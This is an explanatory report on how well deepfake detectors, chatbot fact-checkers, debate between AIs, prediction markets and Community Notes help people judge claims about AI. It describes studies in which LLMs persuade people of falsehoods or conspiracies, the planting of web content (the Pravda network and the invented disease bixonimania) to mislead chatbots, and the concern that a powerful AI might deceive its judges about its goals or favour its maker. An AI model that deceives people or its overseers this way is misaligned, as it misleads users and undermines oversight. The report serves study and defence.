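Detection software looks for traces that AI generators leave in the image or sound, so it doesn't need a record of the file's origin. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake videos and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 200 of every 1,000 videos are fake, it flags 180 fakes and 40 real videos, so 82% of the flagged videos are fake. If only ten are fake, it flags nine fakes and about 50 real videos, so only 15% of the flagged videos are fake. The same result can therefore be much stronger evidence on a site full of fakes than in an ordinary news feed, but a viewer who sees only "probably AI-generated" can't tell how strong it is.

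She must also decide when to overrule the software. People did this badly in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was more accurate on its own. Judging a video may be different, because a viewer can notice that a politician is wearing a ring he lost years ago. Software that looks only for technical traces would miss this. But she could also dismiss a correct warning because the video confirms what she already believes.

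A detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will distinguish next year's AI-generated videos from real ones. Developers train it on videos from the generators available at the time, and newer generators may leave different traces. A useful trial would test viewers alone, the detector alone and viewers using the detector on videos from the latest generators, and report how often viewers followed the detector when it was wrong.

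## AI chatbots as fact-checkers and debaters

Unlike detection software, which assesses images or recordings, a chatbot can assess almost any claim, explain its verdict and answer objections. Someone who doubts a headline about an escaped AI model can paste it into ChatGPT and get an answer within a minute. Whether this helps depends on how often the answer is right and what the person does with it, and researchers have to measure the two separately.

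### An early test with ChatGPT

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said which headlines they believed, and others said which they would share. They were randomly assigned to see no fact-checks, human-written fact-checks, fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, or a button they could click to reveal ChatGPT's answer.

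| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. People who saw its fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no fact-checks. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

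The damage came from the wrong and uncertain verdicts. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points, and when it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. These six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. DeVerna and colleagues found no significant benefit from the 18 correct warnings to offset this. They did this analysis after the main one, and it rests on very few headlines.

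ChatGPT's verdicts did contain useful information. Thirteen of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true, so someone who believed everything except what it called false would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly. But participants could not have known this, and many may have taken "unsure" as a reason to lean towards believing a false story.

The same rule would fail in an ordinary news feed, where most warnings could be false alarms, as with video detectors. If 5 of every 100 headlines were false, about four in five of ChatGPT's "false" verdicts would be wrong.

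People who chose to reveal ChatGPT's answer were 29 points more likely than those who did not to believe the false headlines it had correctly flagged. About half the participants opened nearly every fact-check and the rest opened only a few, so the comparison is mostly between two different groups of people and probably doesn't show that the warnings backfired.

### Newer chatbots on claims already checked

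ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 later LLMs on about 6,100 claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The LLMs had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdict on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say they lacked information. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1, weighting each step of the scale equally.

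Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 when they relied on what they had learned in training. Models that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search and rarely cited a page. The test is strict, since a model gets no credit for answering "Mostly false" when PolitiFact rated the claim "False".

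GPT-4o got the highest score, 0.90, when the researchers gave it summaries of the PolitiFact articles that seemed most relevant. The right article was almost always among them, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the LLM mainly had to find the right summary and copy the answer. Web search worked partly the same way, as 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

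These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot judges a claim that nobody has checked yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes such a case, in which users of X turned to Grok, the platform's chatbot, while AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled war videos were spreading. A new claim about an AI system poses the same difficulty on the day it appears, and someone may also have planted false pages for the chatbot to find.

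### Fact-checks on request

People can tag the chatbots Grok or Perplexity under a post on X and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted nearly 1.7 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

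On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so the chatbots were not necessarily wrong when their ratings differed. The version of Grok that developers can use directly was about as close to the fact-checkers as they were to each other.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks made readers' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. They did much better than ChatGPT's fact-checks in the earlier experiment, most likely because their verdicts were more accurate. We can't be sure, because the two experiments used different posts and participants.

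Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans, and people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Each side may therefore end up with a fact-checker that the other side distrusts. Asking both gives a reader some protection, because if their answers flatly contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

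Chatbots are far faster than the user-written notes on X. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok typically replied within a minute. Only 968 of the posts ever displayed a note, and the median note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that receive notes.

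A chatbot can also confirm that a post is true, which is useful because most news is true. X's algorithm never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, although contributors had written 2,981 such notes on these posts, more than a quarter of all the notes on them.

Fast fact-checks from chatbots may lead people to write fewer Community Notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok joined X to project later activity on Community Notes. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop in proposed notes but don't claim to have shown that Grok caused it, and something else could have. If Grok was responsible, chatbots would be reducing the human fact-checking that they draw on.

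### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Readers can also argue with a chatbot's verdict, and these conversations can change beliefs that people have held for years. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it.
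2. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100.
3. The participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the LLM, which took about eight minutes on average. For a randomly chosen majority, the LLM had instructions to argue against the theory, using the participant's own evidence as a starting point. With the others, it discussed a neutral subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.
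4. The participant rated the same sentence again.

In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the comparison group. About 27% of those who had discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first group again after two months, belief had not measurably recovered. Even if everyone who did not reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

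These are large effects for a short conversation, and they held for political conspiracy theories such as fraud in the 2020 US election. The LLM's claims also seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of them and rated 127 true and one misleading.

The study shows much less about discernment. The LLM's task was to argue against whatever theory the participant named, and nearly all of the theories were false, so an LLM that could talk people out of any belief, true or false, would have produced similar results. Only 1.2% of participants named a clearly true theory, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Their belief in it did not fall on average, which is encouraging, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

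Costello and colleagues think the conversations worked because the LLM could respond to each person's own evidence, whereas a standard leaflet may address evidence the reader never relied on. Most of what the LLM wrote was factual argument, but each conversation also contained encouragement and other social cues, so the study could not isolate which part changed people's minds. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI and institutions, which suggests that the facts were not the only cause.

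In experiments with 2,724 Americans, GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). People therefore can't treat a change of mind after talking to a chatbot as evidence that the chatbot was right.

### Advisers that are always wrong

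People who use the same chatbot every day might learn whether to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

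The table shows how many people adopted the LLM's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's view before the fifth conversation | Learned the correct answers? | LLM had been right four times | LLM had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Very unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
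| Confident and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers became more careful with an LLM that had misled them. Without that feedback, the LLM's record did not significantly affect how careful people were, even after four false answers in a row. Trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes.

In the first experiment, participants answered the fifth question correctly 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards, which is no real change. But their average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%.

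Conversing with people made the LLM more persuasive. In the third experiment, the LLM's answer was always false, and some participants received only a one-line message stating it. On the final question, that message persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the LLM.

In the first two experiments, on questions where participants had been confident, the LLM won 84% of its opening disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions participants were least sure about, arguing for the truth gave it no advantage. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a subject can't spot the flaws in a false argument. If so, the truth may have little advantage in arguments about AI risk, because most readers know little about how AI systems work.

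The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, who were other participants rather than experts. GPT-5 won people over in 83% of conversations, while the humans did so in 65%. Experts may not do much better than GPT-5. Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies by Hackenburg and others, in which LLMs influenced political opinions as effectively as political consultants and expert debaters.

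Commercial chatbots are not wrong every time, and their developers don't tell them to deceive users about physics. The participants in the first three experiments were also psychology students who could not look anything up. The experiments are more useful as evidence about feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI will be in 2050 gets no feedback, so the second and fourth rows of the table match that situation most closely.

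### Working with an AI that is usually right

Most users deal with a chatbot that is right more often than they are but makes mistakes they can't easily see. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, so they chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the LLM was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its own answers were right on exactly 75% of the questions.

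In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to the LLM and answered again. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, but would have reached 75% by copying the LLM's answers. Forecasters with AI assistants also have to judge when to overrule an adviser that is more accurate than they are.

On average, the conversation multiplied the odds participants gave to the LLM's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so they were not completely credulous. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the correct answer even though the LLM's was wrong. In 20 of them, the LLM had switched to the right answer. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Readers can question any chatbot in several ways and look for contradictions,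 but this won't expose one that is consistently wrong.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with an LLM did better than either people or the LLM alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that this was because people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the LLM. On the factual questions, those who talked to the LLM for longer were less likely to be right. Deferring selectively is sensible, but it helps less as LLMs come to know nearly everything their users know.

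In the second experiment, people had far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 paid freelancers read the LLM's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by the LLM, of things to look up to check its answer. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and the best two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

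After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the LLM's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A person who finds that one detail is correct may become surer of the conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere. That is plausible, but the questions that misled the LLM may also have misled anyone who researched them. A researcher could separate these explanations by also testing how views shift on the same questions among people who never saw the LLM's answer.

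### Two AIs argue and a person judges

Debate is a proposed alternative to relying on a single AI adviser. Two copies of an LLM take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question and criticising each other's arguments. A person with less expertise than the models reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Supporters hope that a lie will be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

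Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single LLM argues for one answer. Recchia and colleagues report that studies with human judges by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that a more capable consultant made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with it more often.

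But in these tests the researchers told the consultant which side to take, and it was the wrong side half the time. An ordinary chatbot argues for the answer it rates as correct. Suppose its answers are right 80% of the time, and judges who watch a debate are right 75% of the time. Debate easily beats the consultant, but the judges would be right more often if they followed the ordinary chatbot. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading LLM in which debate or a similar procedure had beaten a chatbot arguing for the answer it rates as correct.

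Their own first experiment included a simple version of such a test, in which half of the participants read two short arguments by the LLM, one for each answer, before the conversation. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The arguments did help when the LLM's own answer was wrong. However, people who had read both sides had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), probably because they had less confidence in an LLM that was usually right.

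Hearing both sides is therefore most useful when the AI makes many mistakes. If hearing both sides raised judges' accuracy by 15 percentage points on questions the AI gets wrong and lowered it by 5 points on questions the AI gets right, the gains and losses would cancel out when the AI was right on 75 questions out of 100. If it was right on 95, the judges would make about four more mistakes than before. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss in their experiment, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) did when weaker LLMs acted as judges. An official might still accept more small errors to avoid a serious one.

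None of the experiments described here was designed to test claims about AI risk. Debate would suit some questions about AI risk, such as whether a safety report supports a headline about it, because the debaters could quote the report and an expert could establish the right answer. A debate about the chance of extinction could still show an official the best case on each side, even though nobody could check the verdict.

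Recchia and colleagues are most concerned about judges who must decide whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The judges would already know what the system says about itself and would probably have seen it answer thousands of other questions correctly. If they worked for the company that built it, they would also have reason to hope the claim was true.

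## What happens when someone tries to mislead the tool

Most experiments on forecasting aids and fact-checking tools test how well they handle ordinary errors, such as a poor guess or an out-of-date fact. But once many people trust a tool, someone may gain by corrupting it. An AI company would benefit if a prediction market showed a low chance of its next model causing a serious incident, and a government would benefit if chatbots repeated its account of a war.

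Someone can plant false information where the tool will read it, or join the people whose bets or votes the tool combines. They can also change what readers see. An outsider might forge a screenshot of a chatbot's verdict, but the company that runs the tool has far more control over its output.

### Pushing a market price

A prediction market has some built-in protection. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 30 cents. Someone who wants the event to look more likely buys contracts until the price reaches 35 cents. An informed trader can now bet against the event for 65 cents and has a 70% chance of receiving $1, for an expected profit of 5 cents. As traders take this bet, the price falls back.

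Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average, because the chance to profit at the manipulator's expense gives other traders a reason to become informed. Their model assumes that these traders are unsure which price the manipulator wants.

In laboratory experiments, prediction markets have mostly withstood attempts at manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found in 2006 that manipulators could not make an experimental market less accurate, because other traders allowed for the bias in the manipulators' offers. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) asked people who could see only the prices to forecast what an asset was worth. Some traders had an incentive to mislead these observers and tried to, but the researchers found no evidence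 that this made the observers' forecasts less accurate.

Prices on a real platform recovered less well. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, the researchers randomly chose to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points, or do nothing. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points and was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and still 5.6 after 60 days.

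Traders correct a price only if they think it is wrong. When a price moves by 5 points, they may reasonably suspect that someone has new information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices did not recover at all if traders adopted the market's estimate as their own. This is less of a problem in the laboratory, where traders typically bet on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn. Laboratory studies also tend to include few markets, so they could easily miss a modest distortion.

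Markets with more traders seem to recover better from distortion. After a week, markets with at least the median number of traders had lost 33% of the distortion, compared with 17% for markets with fewer. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders a second estimate, had lost 47%, compared with 23% for those whose question did not. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance.

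All these markets were also cheap to move, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2. In a follow-up with 110 markets where traders could win real money, the average bet cost about $16 and the results were broadly similar. Neither experiment shows that anyone could cheaply distort a market with millions of dollars at stake.

Markets on AI catastrophe would probably be among the easiest to distort. The main experiment excluded questions that would stay open beyond 2025, and Rasooly and Rozzi accept that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. A trader who pays 65 cents for an expected profit of 5 cents earns about 8%, a good return over a month but a very poor one if she has to wait until 2100. Nobody could collect the winnings from a correct "yes" bet on human extinction, so traders would also have little reason to raise a price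 that someone had pushed too low.

A distorted price can also affect other tools. Cassi AI's forecasting system, for example, reviews any forecast that is far from the market price and may adjust it. An official who consulted both the market and the AI could then treat their estimates as independent, even though the manipulated price had influenced the AI's forecast.

Suspicion of manipulation can do harm by itself. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that people playing managers trusted prices less when they suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies as a result, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

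### Raters with an agenda

Community Notes on X uses a different protection. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other, which also makes good notes easy to block.

In the earlier example, 57 of 60 left-wing raters and 38 of 40 right-wing raters found note A helpful. The simplified formula gave it a helpfulness of 0.45, above X's threshold of 0.40. If five more right-wing raters agree to vote against the note, approval on the right falls from 95% to 84%. The formula then attributes some of the note's approval to its appeal to the left, and its helpfulness drops to just under 0.40. X would hide the note, although 90% of its raters found it helpful.

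Promoting a bad note takes more people. If everyone on the left supports it, the group also needs 80% approval on the right, or four false supporters there for every honest opponent. X's real algorithm has penalties and safeguards that this arithmetic leaves out, so the actual numbers will differ, but a rule that requires agreement generally makes it easier to block notes than to promote them.

Five raters who sincerely dislike an accurate note do as much to block it as five who planned their votes together. X publishes its ratings, so researchers can look for groups that always vote together, but people who share an opinion will also vote alike.

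Notes about AI may be more exposed to manipulation, because the algorithm mainly checks for agreement between left and right. Employees of an AI company, or members of a group campaigning against it, could supply that agreement by themselves. Notes written by X's own AI system may be especially easy to remove, because it sometimes withdraws a note after only three ratings.

### Planting falsehoods for chatbots

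Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence their answers. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims.

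Auditors disagree about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots did so in 33% of their answers. A month later, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

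The researchers, from universities in Britain and Switzerland, criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting as failures some answers that had described a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard replies that some of its questions are deliberately leading, or imitate a propagandist, because real users include people with an agenda. Both positions are reasonable, but the two sides' figures measure different things. NewsGuard's is closer to how often chatbots fail under pressure, and neither shows how often an ordinary user meets a planted falsehood.

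NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. Its customers include AI companies looking for reliable information, and a high failure rate makes its product look more necessary. The figures may still be right, but outsiders need the questions and answers to check them. NewsGuard's later audits still find high rates. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time on a test of ten claims.

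The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than a successful campaign to corrupt chatbots. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 responded to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to the researchers' own questions about very specific claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that a successful campaign would have led chatbots to cite the sites in answers to all kinds of questions.

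That argument is weak, because a propagandist would do best to publish on topics that nobody else has covered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes targeting such data voids as the method that hostile states may be using. The pattern in the 34 answers therefore fits both explanations. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their results do suggest that planted falsehoods have little effect where good sources are plentiful.

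A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by groups aligned with them. Each story became two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots in July 2026, and NPR's journalists judged the answers.

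The chatbots clearly debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They were also less likely than search engines to leave a false story completely unchallenged, so going back to ordinary search would not protect readers. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the stories. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. NPR did count mixed answers as failures, including one from Meta AI that did not cast doubt on a false story until its sixth paragraph.

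Web access helps chatbots with claims that fact-checkers have already covered, but it also exposes them to new material that fact-checkers have not yet covered. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the rate of false answers doubled in the year to August 2025. Over that year, developers gave chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions.

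### A disease that does not exist

Far fewer than 3.6 million articles can mislead a chatbot. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where chatbots get their information. She and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints.

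The preprints contained obvious jokes. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". Even so, Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

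The timing suggests that little false material was needed to mislead the chatbots. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), one of the fake preprints, went online on 6 May 2024, after those answers, according to its withdrawal notice. The chatbots must therefore have relied on the blog posts or the other preprint. The server did not withdraw *Bixonimania* until April 2026.

Osmanovic Thunström showed that chatbots could repeat the claim, but she did not count how often they did. Some of the answers were responses to questions that used the name bixonimania, which is a perfect data void because nobody else had ever used the word. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said that chatbots given only a list of symptoms first suggested real conditions, such as allergies, and mentioned bixonimania after ruling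 those out.

Researchers made the same mistake when they cited a fake preprint in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the condition look more credible to chatbots. A reader who practised lateral reading could then have found a chatbot's answer, a preprint and a journal article that all agreed, though all three relied on the same invented condition. The same could happen with an invented result about an AI model, because much AI research also appears first as preprints.

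### How an attack changes a tool's value

Suppose a checker judges 90% of ordinary claims correctly, but only 50% of the claims that someone has targeted by planting false evidence. Its overall accuracy depends on how many claims are targeted. For a targeted share t:

accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − t) + 0.5 × t = 0.9 − 0.4t

The table compares two shares. It also shows the results if the checker can recognise targeted claims and decline to answer, leaving users to judge those claims themselves, with 75% accuracy.

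| | 5% of claims targeted | 40% of claims targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Checker answers everything | 88% | 74% |
| Checker declines targeted claims | 89% | 84% |
| Share of the checker's errors that are on targeted claims, if it answers everything | 21% | 77% |

If 5% of claims are targeted, the attack hardly affects overall accuracy. If 40% are, users who followed the checker would be slightly less accurate than if they had judged every claim themselves. A developer who tested the checker only on ordinary claims would report 90% accuracy in both cases.

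The targeted share is also likely to be higher among the claims people choose to check, because they mostly check claims that seem suspicious or are disputed. The share may grow as the checker becomes more popular, since there is more to gain from misleading it, so good early results may not last.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which claims the checker gets wrong. If the targeted 5% includes the one claim that decides whether a government regulates AI, the checker's answer on that claim would be no more reliable than a coin toss. Users would probably still trust it, because they have seen it answer so many other questions correctly.

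### Which defences work

Propagandists can get round a block on their known sites by posting elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

Publishing reliable information where little exists looks more promising. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers have also found that LLMs may answer much better once their training data includes fact-checkers' articles. But this defence is slow, because someone has to write the articles and developers have to train a new model on them. It also needs fact-checkers, whose funding some platforms have cut.

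Companies sometimes correct individual failures. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those searches, and Google said it had updated some answers. Neither response shows that the tools would do better on other false stories, so a fair retest would need new ones.

Users can protect themselves a little. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, advises asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better, though he bases this on experience rather than a controlled test. Users can also open the pages that an AI cites. A study that NPR describes found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries, so this check will sometimes expose a problem. It would not have helped with bixonimania, because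 the cited page did describe the disease.

### When the supplier has a stake in the answer

AI companies build many of these tools and also make many of the claims people want to check. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT whether OpenAI's latest model is safe. SpaceXAI develops AI models, owns X, and runs the AI system that wrote about half of the notes X displayed in June 2026. A company in this position could try to avoid regulation by making its products seem safer than they are, or to attract investors by making them seem more powerful.

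When a company releases a new model, nearly everything written about the model's safety in the first few days comes from the company or repeats its announcement. The company has filled a data void without having to interfere with its chatbot. Any chatbot that searches the web, including a competitor's, will find mostly the company's account.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that AI systems people rely on for knowledge should demonstrate their competence, make it possible to show when they are wrong, and come with records of where information originated. These requirements are sensible, but they come from a company that would have to meet them, and the paper doesn't test them.

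Forethought suggests that AI companies build the tools, because they have the computing power to build the best ones. Organisations with less money but fewer conflicts of interest could test the tools and publish the results, since testing costs less than building. Open records of how a tool works would also help to settle disputes about whether it deserves trust.

Such an organisation could check whether chatbots favour their makers by having two companies' chatbots judge the same safety claims from both companies. Suppose company A's chatbot accepts 80% of A's claims and 60% of B's, while B's chatbot accepts 70% of each. This 20-point disagreement about how the companies compare would suggest that at least one chatbot favours its maker. A difference in the accuracy of the companies' claims wouldn't explain it, because both chatbots judged the same claims.

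This comparison can't detect a bias that both chatbots share, and both companies benefit if people underestimate the dangers of AI in general. To look for a shared bias, the organisation would need claims that outsiders can check, such as a company's description of what a published safety test found.
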